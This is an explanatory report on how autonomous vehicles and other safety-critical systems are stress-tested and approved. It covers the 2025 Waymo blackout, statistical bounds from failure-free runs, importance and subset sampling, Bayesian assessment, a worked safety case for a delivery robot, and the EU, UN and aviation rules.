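On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. According to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025), hundreds of traffic signals went dark. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of driverless taxis from Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

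Waymo had prepared its cars for dark traffic signals. The cars treated such a junction as a four-way stop, where vehicles halt and take turns, and sometimes requested confirmation before continuing. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars requested confirmation at about the same time that a backlog built up. Some of them waited too long for an answer and added to the congestion.

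Waymo says it introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment and that they worked in smaller power cuts. But a queue can build up quickly once requests arrive faster than the company can answer them. Suppose it can answer 20 requests a minute. It can keep up with 15 a minute, but at 40 the queue grows by 20 every minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes another 15 minutes to reach the front.

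A test of one car at one dark signal could not reveal this problem, however accurate the simulator. The car could stop, request confirmation, receive an answer within seconds and pass the test. To find the problem, testers would have to include the confirmation service in the test and simulate a large part of the fleet at once.

Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy at Stanford University, points out that some robotaxis were also blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote assistance treat each car separately. The 7,000 crossings are evidence that the basic rule for dark signals often worked, but they do not give a failure rate because the company did not say how many cars got stuck.

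Waymo paused its service, had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in stages. It then announced software updates that give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency plans and its training for police and other first responders.

The software change should reduce requests, but it may also remove some confirmations that would have prevented a mistake. Testing it therefore requires a simulated city-wide power cut with many cars, as well as individual dark junctions where the right decision is to wait.

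## How much does a passed stress test say about the probability of failure?

A single collision in a valid test disproves the claim that a car never hits a pedestrian, but passes cannot prove it, because the next run may fail. Passes can support the weaker claim that failures are rarer than some stated rate, if the runs are a fair sample of the situations the car will meet.

### Counting failure-free runs

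Let p be the probability that a run fails when the disturbances follow the disturbance model. One run passes with probability 1 − p, and N independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)^N. To support the claim that p is below 0.001, a tester needs a streak of passes so long that a system with p = 0.001 would rarely achieve it. By convention, "rarely" means at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^N ≤ 0.05, which gives N ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

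For p = 0.001, the tester needs 2,995 runs without a failure. When p is small, the number of runs needed is close to 3/p, so a value of p ten times smaller requires about ten times as many runs.

Testers call this "95% confidence", but it does not mean that the system has a 95% chance of being good enough. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 designs, of which 990 each fail once in 1,000 runs on average and 10 never fail. About 50 of the bad designs will pass all 2,995 runs by luck, along with the 10 good ones, so about five out of six designs that pass are bad.

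Corso and colleagues give a different bound for the case without failures, based on Hoeffding's inequality. It requires 2e^(−2Np²) ≤ 0.05, which for p = 0.001 means about 1.84 million runs, over 600 times as many as the first formula requires. The inequality limits how far an observed failure rate can stray from the true one. The bound requires so many runs because the inequality holds for any true rate, including one half, where results vary the most. A tester who has seen no failures can use the first formula instead.

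Both formulas assume independent runs. If a tester makes ten near-copies of each scenario, and the copies always pass or fail together, then 3,000 passes count as only 300 independent passes and support a bound of 1% instead of 0.1%. Li and colleagues describe a set of 52 scenarios of which only four were distinct. The other 48 differed in objects that did not affect how the car should drive. They also criticise studies that publish failure rates without any measure of statistical validity.

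Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, drop the assumption that test runs are independent. They treat the chance that a run fails right after a failed run as a second unknown, and ask how confident the assessor is that runs influence each other.

### One catastrophic failure per billion hours

Some safety-critical equipment in civil aircraft must fail less than once per billion hours. By the 3/p rule, demonstrating this takes about three billion hours of operation without a failure, or 342,000 years. A thousand test aircraft flying day and night would need 342 years, during which nobody could change the software.

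In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA worked through a requirement ten times stricter, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets it fails once in ten billion hours on average. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1,141,550 years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years to produce the first failure. They add that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

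They also examined three ways around the problem. One is to extrapolate from how debugging has gone so far. In an earlier experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. If this trend continued, and the program handled ten inputs per second, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement. The last bug would cause so few failures that finding it would take about 340,000 years. For five other programs, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

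Another way to shorten testing is to run the tests faster than real time. This can work for a system that receives one input a day. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time to a failure falls to 1.3 years. But a flight control system handles ten or more inputs per second, and its computer usually can't process them much faster than that.

The third way is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote on the output. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and do so independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But if one failure in 1,000 is common to both, they will fail together a hundred times as often. Engineers would again have to observe extremely rare events to rule out such a small overlap by experiment.

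As Littlewood and Strigini recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), their 1993 paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, found that good engineering practice, redundancy and testing each support claims of dependability only up to a point. Combining them supports stronger claims, but in some real applications these still fell several orders of magnitude short of the level required. The honest options were then to deploy the system with limited confidence, not to deploy it, or to set a less demanding requirement and defend it openly as a decision about acceptable risk.

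Computers have since become much faster. If 10,000 of them each simulated 1,000 hours of operation per hour, they would complete three billion hours in less than two weeks. Littlewood and Strigini accept that this much simulated testing is now feasible, but point out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test oracle can be fully trusted. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the oracle overlooks a certain type of crash, further runs will not remove that doubt, nor will they remove doubts about errors in the simulator.

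The lowest failure probability that anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on the available evidence. A nuclear protection system with a few lines of code, for example, allows stronger claims than air traffic control. The two researchers reject the common reading that they set a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴. Strigini (2025) said in a workshop talk that writing out the probabilistic argument may show that a claim is outlandish, but also that engineers could support a more modest version by collecting the missing evidence.

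### Reweighting runs chosen to be hard

Stress testers do not draw their test runs at random, so they cannot put their results directly into these formulas. Suppose 1% of pedestrians in real traffic run across the road, but a tester makes half of the simulated pedestrians do the same to see more collisions.

| Pedestrians | Share in traffic | Share in tests | Runs | Collisions | Weight | Weighted collisions |
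|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 1% | 50% | 5,000 | 500 | 0.02 | 10 |
| Walking | 99% | 50% | 5,000 | 1 | 1.98 | 1.98 |

The car crashed in 5% of the tests, far more often than it would in traffic. To correct for this, the tester weights each run by the share of such runs in traffic divided by their share in the tests. The weighted collisions add up to about 12 in 10,000 runs, or 0.12%. The single collision with a walking pedestrian counts as much as 99 collisions with running ones, so a second one, by chance, would have raised the estimate to 0.14%.

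Even if the car had passed all 10,000 tests, the tester could not claim a failure probability below 3/10,000, because only 5,000 of the tests involved walking pedestrians, who make up almost all of the traffic. The bound for walking pedestrians is therefore 3/5,000. If every simulated pedestrian had been running, the tests would have supported no bound for walking ones, because a car that passes hard tests may fail easier ones.

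The general method is called importance sampling. The tester draws disturbances from a substitute distribution q, which makes failures more common, and calculates

P̂ = (1/N) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over all runs that failed,

where p(x) is the disturbance model. The distribution q must give every failure that can really occur some chance of appearing in the tests.

A simple system shows how much work this can save. Its one disturbance follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and the system fails when the disturbance exceeds 4. The probability of failure, p, is 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, or about one in 31,600. With N runs of plain random sampling, the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(Np), so an error of 10% requires 100/p runs, or about 3.2 million.

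The tester can instead draw the disturbances from a bell curve centred on 4, so that about half of the runs fail. The weight of a disturbance x is then exp(8 − 4x), which is 0.00034 at x = 4 and 0.000006 at x = 5. About 450 runs now give the same 10% error, roughly 7,000 times fewer than before.

In theory, the best q would contain only failures, each in proportion to its real likelihood. Every run would then have the same weight, and the estimate would have no error. But the tester would already need to know the failure probability to construct this distribution, so practical methods try to approximate the distribution from the failures found so far.

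A bad approximation can be worse than plain sampling because it can miss a group of failures. Suppose the system also fails when the disturbance is below −4, which doubles the true probability. A bell curve centred on 4 produces such a value less than once in 10¹⁵ runs. The tester would see the same 450 results as before and report the same small error, but the estimate would be half the true probability.

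Corso and colleagues treat very large weights as a warning sign, because a few runs then dominate the result. As safeguards, they mention limiting the weights or combining the estimate with one from plain sampling. In this example, however, no large weight would appear in 450 runs, and plain sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to find a failure on the other side.

### When the disturbance model is wrong

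The estimate also depends on p(x), which the tester has to supply. Suppose the real standard deviation is 1.2 instead of the assumed 1. A disturbance above 4 then has a probability of 4.3 × 10⁻⁴, or about one in 2,300, so failures are 14 times as common as the tester believes. The tester's 95% interval, about 2.5 to 3.8 × 10⁻⁵, is far below the true value, and more runs would narrow the interval without correcting the error.

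The estimated probability of a rare failure is so sensitive to the model because it depends on the model's tail, the part that describes extreme values. Widening this bell curve by 20% only raises the probability that the disturbance exceeds 1 from 16% to 20%. Engineers can easily miss such a small difference in the middle of the curve when they fit a model to a small set of measurements.

Values in the tail may also have a different cause from the rest of the curve. Suppose one sensor reading in 10,000 is a glitch that is always large enough to make the system fail, so that glitches cause three times as many failures as ordinary noise. An engineer who fits a bell curve to 1,000 recorded readings has a 90% chance of having no glitches in the data. Measuring the tail directly can take about as much data as measuring the failure rate.

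Importance sampling does at least let the tester explore this uncertainty without running the simulator again. The tester can keep the 450 results, recalculate the weights with a standard deviation of 1.2, and get the new estimate with an error of about 8%. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, note that their method allows this retrospective analysis. Publishing results for a range of plausible models gives a more honest picture than a single precise figure.

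In *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment*, Moss, Gupta and colleagues (2021) propose learning the disturbance model from data. Their program runs a simulator several times, compares the positions the car perceives with the true ones, and fits a distribution to the errors. This avoids having to describe every possible fault in a camera image, but the learned model can only be as good as the simulated sensors.

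Their framework also measures how severe the failures are, using the speed at which the vehicles approach each other when they collide. Besides the average and the worst case, it calculates two measures from finance: the value at risk, which is the severity that only a chosen small share of collisions exceeds, and the average severity of the collisions beyond it. These figures describe the collisions that a search has found, which may differ from those that would happen on the road.

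### Estimates from published experiments

Adaptive stress testing cannot estimate the overall probability of failure by itself, so Lipkis and Agogino, also of NASA, combined it with importance sampling. In their test case, a small aircraft approaches a runway in gusty wind and fails if it lands too far to either side. The aircraft does not correct its course, so its final position follows a bell curve and the researchers could calculate the exact probability of failure, 4.023 × 10⁻¹³. Random simulation would need about 2.5 trillion runs on average to produce the first failure.

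The researchers trained a learning program on 25,000 runs to find the gusts most likely to push the aircraft off the runway. They then sampled around these gusts in 10 million more runs and reweighted the results. They estimated the probability of this failure at 3.253 × 10⁻¹³, which is 19% below the true value, with a standard deviation of 1.378 × 10⁻¹³. The estimate is imprecise, but it has the right order of magnitude for an event that random simulation would almost certainly have missed.

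The researchers warn that if the learning program has not finished learning, the estimate is consistently too low, which makes the system look safer than it is. They suggest also running a plain random simulation for an independent upper limit. Ten million such runs without a failure would put that limit at 3 × 10⁻⁷, about a million times higher than their estimate. The exact failure probability of a real aircraft is unknown and could be anywhere below that limit.

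Subset simulation avoids having to guess where the failures are. It breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For the system that fails above 4, a tester could proceed as follows:

1. Run 1,000 random disturbances and keep the most dangerous 10%, which will be those above about 1.28.
2. Make small random changes to these to produce 1,000 new disturbances that are all above 1.28, in the proportions that the disturbance model implies. Keep the most dangerous 10% again, now those above about 2.33.
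3. Repeat the second step until a sizeable share of the runs fail.

After four rounds, the threshold is about 3.72, and in the fifth round 32% of the runs exceed 4. The estimated probability of exceeding 4 is therefore 0.1⁴ × 0.32 = 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. With 5,000 runs, this estimate has a relative error of at least 20%, because runs that descend from the same earlier run resemble each other.

*From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of driving-system tests that includes practitioners' views, discusses a study in which researchers learned a distribution of traffic situations from real data and then applied subset simulation. The practitioners said they already use similar techniques, but that these work poorly when a scenario has many variables.

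*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) presents an algorithm that gradually adapts a mixture of sampling distributions, which helps when failures occur in separate groups. In the paper's numerical examples, the algorithm accurately estimated probabilities between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁵.

The usual margin of error is reliable only when the number of runs is large. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator whose guarantee holds for a limited number of runs. Neither advance corrects a wrong disturbance model.

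Most of these methods have been tested only on simple driving programs. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial software for self-driving trucks in a scenario where a truck and another vehicle come together in one lane. The simulations added errors to the other vehicle's perceived position. A simple textbook driving model crashed in 40% of random simulations, while the commercial software did not crash in any of 2,000.

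By the 3/p rule, those 2,000 runs support a failure probability below 0.15% for this one scenario and noise model. That is a weak bound for a manoeuvre that trucks encounter every day. Software that crashed once in 1,000 such manoeuvres would still have a 14% chance of passing all 2,000 runs.

Two search methods found collisions. Adaptive stress testing produced one in 94.6% of 300 runs. The other method trains a generative model on the most dangerous 30% of the noise sequences, draws new sequences from it and trains again, gradually approaching the ideal distribution q. It produced only nine collisions in 300 runs (about 3%), but they were more varied than those from adaptive stress testing and far more likely under the noise model. Neither percentage is an estimate of how often the truck would crash in traffic. Warner and colleagues considered four of the nine collisions unavoidable and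 blamed the planning software for the other five.

The simulated sensor noise follows an assumed bell curve rather than measurements from a real sensor. The curve represents the largest errors a specification would allow, with a standard deviation of 2 metres for a vehicle 50 metres ahead. The argument for this choice is that a sensor that meets the specification should make the truck at least as safe as the simulation suggests. This is reasonable for the size of the errors. But a moderate error that lasts several seconds may be more dangerous than larger ones that change from moment to moment, so the specification would also have to limit how long errors last.

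### Coverage and when to stop

Testers without trustworthy probabilities can instead check how thoroughly their tests cover the space of possible disturbances. One measure is dispersion, the largest distance from any point in that space to its nearest test. Suppose pedestrians can move at 0 to 3 metres per second and the tester has tried 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The speed farthest from its nearest test is 3, so the dispersion is 1.5. Adding a test at 2.5 reduces it to 0.5.

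Dispersion depends only on the point farthest from any test, so Corso and colleagues also describe an average version. The tester lays a grid over the space, measures the distance from each grid point to the nearest test, and converts the average distance into a score between 0 and 100%. With grid points at 0, 1, 2 and 3 metres per second, the first three tests score 50% and all four score 62.5%. Four tests at the grid points would score 100%, even if the car hit every pedestrian who walked at 1.5 metres per second.

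Discrepancy measures how evenly the tests are spread. For any region, it is the difference between the region's share of the tests and its share of the space. If speeds below 1 metre per second make up a third of the range but eight out of ten tests use them, the difference is 47 percentage points. The star discrepancy is the largest difference over all regions considered, so a low value means that none of them has far too many or too few tests for its size.

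Both measures become impractical when there are many variables. A run of the crossing experiment can involve 600 numbers, and trying every combination of just two values for each would take about 10¹⁸⁰ runs. Testers can instead measure coverage of the states that the vehicles reach, such as their positions and speeds. But some states are impossible to reach, so the score may never approach 100%, and nobody knows the maximum in advance.

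One stopping rule for this case is based on growth, the increase in coverage per additional test. If the last 1,000 tests raised coverage only from 41.0% to 41.1%, the tester may decide to stop. But growth may also have slowed because the search is stuck, so it is sensible to try a different search method first.

A stopping rule based on failure-free runs is easier to pass if engineers can start again after a failure. Suppose the rule requires 2,995 runs in a row without a failure, and after each failure the engineers change the software and restart the count, but none of their changes helps. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 runs has a 5% chance of passing on each attempt, but a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. The record of the successful attempt looks the same as that of a good system, so an assessor needs to see the unsuccessful attempts too.

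Coverage scores and failure probabilities both leave out disturbances that nobody has listed. For example, the disturbance model assigns the workers with the mirror a probability of zero. If a car meets an unlisted disturbance once in a million hours and handles it badly one time in ten, that alone causes one failure per ten million hours. This is a hundred times the rate that aviation allows for its most critical equipment. Neither full coverage nor a perfect estimate for the listed disturbances would reveal these failures.

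### Using evidence from before the tests

In the laboratory with 1,000 designs, most of those that passed were bad because good designs were rare. Bayesian inference accounts for this by starting from a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible values of p before the tests, and updating it with the results. In that laboratory, passing raises the probability that a design is good from 1% to 17%.

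Assessors of a real car seldom know enough to write down a complete prior. Choosing a mathematically convenient one adds assumptions they cannot justify, and these can determine the result when the data contain few or no failures. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) therefore develops conservative Bayesian inference for autonomous vehicles. The assessor makes only a limited statement, such as "I am 80% confident that p is at most 1 in 10,000", and the method gives the least favourable result across all priors that fit it.

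For N runs without a failure, their theorem leads to this confidence that p is at most a required bound p₀:

θ(1 − ε)^N / [θ(1 − ε)^N + (1 − θ)(1 − p₀)^N],

where θ is the assessor's prior confidence that p is at most ε, a stricter target than p₀. In the least favourable case, a good system only just meets the target and a bad one only just misses the required bound, which makes the two as hard to tell apart as possible. With ε at 1 in 10,000 and p₀ at 1 in 1,000, the formula gives the following numbers:

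| Prior confidence that p is at most 1 in 10,000 | Failure-free runs needed for 95% confidence that p is at most 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | None |

An assessor with strong prior evidence can thus skip most of the 2,995 runs, while one with weak evidence needs more than 2,995. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that high prior confidence could make the required test mileage feasible. It adds that the tests must use the software version that the claim covers.

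The last row of the table shows that someone who is confident enough beforehand needs no tests, so the argument is only as good as the reasons for that confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means, and on how many of the similar systems that passed the same checks later turned out to be free of dangerous faults. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that hardly anyone records such outcomes, for example how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

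A single failure during the tests greatly increases the number of runs needed. Under the least favourable prior, good systems are then almost perfect, so the observed failure is strong evidence that the system is not good. The assessor therefore also has to state the lowest failure probability that is technically possible, given that tyres burst and engines fail. If that is one in a million, an assessor with 80% prior confidence needs about 8,500 runs if one fails, compared with 1,731 if none do.

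Evidence from driving can also accumulate in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a scheme called confidence bootstrapping, in which a company starts with a small deployment and expands it as failure-free driving accumulates. At each stage, the company has to estimate the risk only for a limited period ahead. For example, if p is at most 0.001, the risk of a failure in the next 30 runs is at most 3%, even though the evidence is far too weak to give useful assurance about a million runs.

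Conditions often change between stages, and assessors then tend to either keep all the old evidence or discard it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, look for an option between these two. In their example, a car has driven in a city through the winter, and the assessor wants to make a claim about the summer. Difficult situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous.

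After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the assessor's confidence that p is at most 1 in 1,000 is 84.4% without any winter evidence and 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. The 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. The figures are illustrative and do not come from a real car. The 90% is a judgement and does not follow from the shares of difficult situations, because a car may meet fewer difficult situations in summer and still fail more often if its cameras work poorly in low sun.

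More winter scenarios can also raise confidence only up to a limit, which depends on the assessor's prior confidence in the car and on the 90%. To exceed that limit, the assessor needs more driving in summer or better reasons to believe that summer is no more dangerous.

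## How does stress-test evidence enter a safety argument and an approval decision?

Whoever decides whether to approve a vehicle should not rely on a single confidence figure, because tests, proofs, calculations and driving records each provide only part of the evidence needed and have to be weighed together. Developers can combine them in an assurance case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Vehicle regulators usually call it a safety case.

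In an assurance case, the claim is the statement to be supported, the evidence is the results that bear on it, and the argument is the reasoning for why those results support the claim. The case should also include its assumptions and its known doubts, which are weaknesses the developers have noticed but not removed.

### A small case for a delivery robot

Suppose a company wants to run a delivery robot on pavements at up to 1.5 metres per second, roughly walking pace. The robot's declared domain is paved footways in daylight, dry or wet but free of ice. The company claims that within this domain, the robot stops before touching any pedestrian who stands in or crosses its path, provided the person is first visible at least 2 metres ahead.

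The argument is that the robot can stop within 1.5 metres, which leaves half a metre to spare. It needs at most 0.3 seconds to detect the person and another 0.2 seconds for the brakes to act, and it covers 0.75 metres in that time. Braking at 1.5 metres per second squared takes another 0.75 metres.

| Step in the argument | Main evidence | Assumption | Known doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot detects the person within 0.3 seconds | Stress tests in simulation and with dummies | Simulated images resemble those from the real camera | Few tests include people who are crouching |
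| After detection, it stops within 1.05 metres | Mathematical proof | The brakes act within 0.2 seconds and deliver the stated deceleration | The model treats the pavement as level |
| The brakes deliver that deceleration throughout the domain | Measurements with a fully loaded robot on wet and dry paving | The operator maintains the brakes | Nobody has measured braking on wet leaves |
| The robot slows down if its brakes become weaker | Runtime monitor, tested by fault injection | The monitor measures deceleration correctly | The monitor notices a slippery surface only once the robot brakes on it |
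| The declared domain matches the streets | Field data from a supervised trial | Later streets resemble those in the trial | The trial took place in summer |

The proof no longer applies if wet leaves reduce the deceleration to 0.8 metres per second squared. The robot then needs 2.16 metres to stop and can hit someone 2 metres away. Once the monitor measures the weaker braking, it lowers the top speed to 1.2 metres per second, so the robot again stops within 1.5 metres. Testers check the monitor by weakening the brakes or feeding it false speed readings.

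Detection has no such proof and relies on stress tests. Field data are useful mainly for checking the assumptions and recording situations that nobody thought to simulate. They can also bound the failure rate. After 20,000 encounters without a failure, the rule of thumb for failure-free runs puts the rate below 0.015% per encounter, if the encounters were independent and typical. The company must not count an encounter as a success if an attendant grabbed the robot to prevent a failure.

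The wording of the claim matters as much as the evidence. The main claim leaves out a person who walks straight towards the robot. At 1.4 metres per second, that person covers 2.1 metres in the 1.5 seconds the robot takes to stop, so the two can touch while the robot is still moving. The company needs a separate claim for such encounters, and a reviewer should ask why the main claim excludes them.

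### What a new failure does to the argument

Suppose a search now finds that the robot takes 0.9 seconds to detect a person who crouches to tie a shoelace with the low sun behind them. Engineers repeat the situation with the real robot and a dummy and measure the same delay. With that delay, the robot needs 2.4 metres to stop, so the claim is false as it stands. The proof and the brake measurements are still valid because they concern what happens after detection, but they cannot make up for the late detection.

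The company can repair the detection software. It can also narrow the domain to exclude low sun, but then the robot has to recognise when the sun is too low. Or it can reduce the top speed to 1 metre per second, at which the robot stops within 1.43 metres even after a delay of 0.9 seconds. This last option assumes that no other situation causes a longer delay, and the engineers cannot know that from one failure.

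They also have to find out why the earlier tests missed the problem. If the test scenes rarely included crouching people, they may also have included too few small children and wheelchair users. The failure then weakens the evidence that the robot can detect anyone close to the ground, even in groups it has not yet failed to detect.

Sometimes a discovery overturns an assumption about the environment. Ono, Selva and colleagues (2026), in *Planetary Exploration 3.0*, describe how the OSIRIS-REx spacecraft found the surface of the asteroid Bennu unexpectedly rocky. This made the planned lidar-guided touchdown too risky, so the mission switched to an experimental method that used camera images. Tests of the lidar method on smoother ground could have been correct and still have lost most of their relevance. Ono and colleagues argue that engineering from fixed requirements assumes people can specify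 a system's behaviour in advance, and that this assumption fails on worlds nobody has visited.

### Why the old test set becomes weaker evidence

After a repair, developers rerun the tests that failed. If those tests now pass, the score on the old test set improves, but the robot may hardly have improved.

Suppose the robot's domain contains 10,000 equally common kinds of difficult situation, and it mishandles 100 of them, or 1%. A random test set of 500 situations reveals five failures. The developers write a special rule for each of these five and change nothing else. The robot now passes all 500 tests, which would normally support a claim that its failure rate is below 0.6%, but it still mishandles 95 of the 10,000 kinds, or 0.95%. A fresh random set of 500 would show about five failures, and the chance of seeing none would be below 1%.

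The old set no longer works as a sample because the developers used its results to decide what to change. This is also true if they add the five failed scenes to a neural network's training data, although the network may then also learn to handle similar scenes. Perhaps all five failures had a common cause, and removing it also fixed 60 other situations. The old set gives a perfect score whether the repair was narrow or broad, so the developers need new tests to find out which it was.

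Developers should still keep the old tests, which can detect whether a later update brings back an old fault. For evidence about situations nobody has examined, they need tests that played no part in the repair. They can set some aside from the beginning or ask another team to produce them. Each time the developers adjust the software to the results of a new set, that set loses value in the same way.

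### What rules and standards ask for

Few rules use the term "stress test", but several require developers to examine situations harsher or rarer than ordinary operation. The rules differ in who decides whether the tests are good enough.

| Document | Status in late 2026 | Stress tests | Who judges their adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Voluntary standard for autonomous products | No fixed set; the developer must justify its choice | An assessor independent of the design team |
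| ISO 21448 | Voluntary standard for road vehicles | Required in substance, with a choice of methods | Mainly the developer, against stated acceptance criteria |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force, amended in March 2026 | Required in substance, as critical and failure scenarios | The approval authority or its technical service |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Waiting for possible objections | Required in substance, without fixed procedures | The authority that grants the approval |
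| DO-178C | Accepted route to approval of aircraft software | Robustness tests required for all but the least critical software | The aviation authority or its representatives |
| US defence guidebook | Guidance | Recommended | Mainly government test teams |

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as the late detection of a crouching person. It classifies situations as known or unknown and as hazardous or harmless. Engineers should reduce the risk from known hazardous situations and search for unknown ones. Search algorithms are well suited to finding the unknown ones, but the developer still has to argue that the search was sufficient, since nobody can count the undiscovered hazards.

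UL 4600 deals with unforeseen hazards through the safety case. It lists many hazards and common mistakes, and the developer must address each one or explain why it does not apply. It also requires measurements in service that could show a claim to be false. For the delivery robot, one such measurement would be how often it stops with less than half a metre to spare.

In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on measurements of this kind to a UN working group. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises the results. The researchers used recorded driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, a measure based on the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 for telling crashes from normal driving, and one based on time to collision scored 0.832. The recordings come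 from human drivers, so the measures may work less well for software that makes different mistakes.

### Automated driving in the EU and at the UN

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires developers of fully automated vehicles to consider more than ordinary traffic, and it distinguishes three kinds of scenario. Nominal scenarios are foreseeable and not critical. Critical scenarios include heavy rain, low sun that dazzles a camera, and unexpected conditions of exceptionally low probability. Failure scenarios involve a defect in the driving system or another part of the vehicle. When applying for approval, the manufacturer must describe how it selected scenarios of all three kinds and which methods and tools it used.

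The manufacturer proposes much of the stress testing, and approval authorities or their technical services assess the result. The rule also sets criteria for judging simulated tests and requires manufacturers to report data from vehicles in service. It defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

The regulation covers passenger and goods vehicles that operate in a predefined area or on a fixed route, and automated valet parking, where a car parks itself in a suitable car park. It does not cover small pavement robots. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment of Automated Valet Parking* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 24 March removed the limit on vehicle numbers for valet parking. For the other uses, the small-series scheme allows at most 1,500 registrations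 of a vehicle type per year, according to Europalov, a Norwegian website on EU law. This cap also limits how many people a fault missed in testing can affect.

UN Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries of the draft on 30 July and gave them six months to object. The regulation will take effect in late January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of them object. A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is for countries such as the United States that use a different treaty. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, explains that each of these countries then decides through its own process whether to adopt all or part of the text.

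Both texts rely on a safety case. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an account by lawyers at Covington, says manufacturers must show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This seems stricter than the EU comparison with manual driving, since not every driver is careful. The lawyers expect manufacturers to test their systems in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and regulators to audit whether the chosen scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. UN News adds that simulation tools must meet strict credibility criteria, which matters because simulated and real results can differ greatly.

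The regulation contains few fixed tests. UN meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe it as relying more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass marks. This lets manufacturers design stress tests for their own systems, but two authorities may accept different amounts of testing. Countries that apply the regulation recognise each other's approvals, so a lenient decision in one can allow the same car onto the roads of many others.

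A draft guidance document should reduce such differences. Its subjects include critical and failure situations, the credibility of simulations, and confirmatory testing, in which the authority checks the manufacturer's results (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Several gaps remain. In September 2026, the British delegation pointed out that the regulation had no provisions for assessing some of its requirements. The delegation also raised the possibility of new requirements for what a car must do when it expects remote support and does not get it, as happened to some Waymo cars during the San Francisco power cut.

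Japan proposed that the working group consider whether systems in which a single AI model performs the whole driving task need their own requirements, citing the difficulty of reproducing their behaviour and finding the cause of an accident. The Netherlands suggested regulating AI through the manufacturer's internal processes, without special AI tests for each product or a new approval for each model update. That would save a great deal of work, but retraining can change how a car responds in situations it previously handled correctly. The manufacturer's internal processes would therefore have to include repeating the stress tests that support the safety case.

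The United States has no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and accepts comments until 31 July 2027. The proposed topics include safety cases and advanced testing methods, so American developers may eventually get more advice on stress tests.

### Aircraft software

Civil aviation has long required a form of robustness testing. DO-178C, published in 2011, is the main guidance for aircraft software. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes meeting DO-178C's objectives as the primary way to obtain approval. The guidance assigns software to levels A to E according to how serious a failure would be, with A the most critical.

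*A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) lists the main demands of DO-178C as tests based on written requirements, analysis of structural coverage (how much of the code those tests run), and traceability (the ability to follow each requirement to its code and tests and back). For levels A to D, DO-178C also calls for robustness tests with abnormal inputs and conditions, such as invalid values, faulty incoming data and missed deadlines. A test with a speed that is not a number would fit this description. DO-178C does not mention searches for rare combinations of plausible events.

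Developers produce the evidence, and in aviation, designated engineering representatives check it. According to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), these representatives evaluate the software at four stages of development, and aviation authorities accredit and oversee them.

A program can meet all these demands and still be dangerous. In *Aircraft Software Certification*, the computer scientist Rushby says that DO-178B, the previous version of the standard, is about correctness and not safety. Engineers analyse safety until they have written the requirements for each subsystem, then mostly check that the software implements those requirements correctly.

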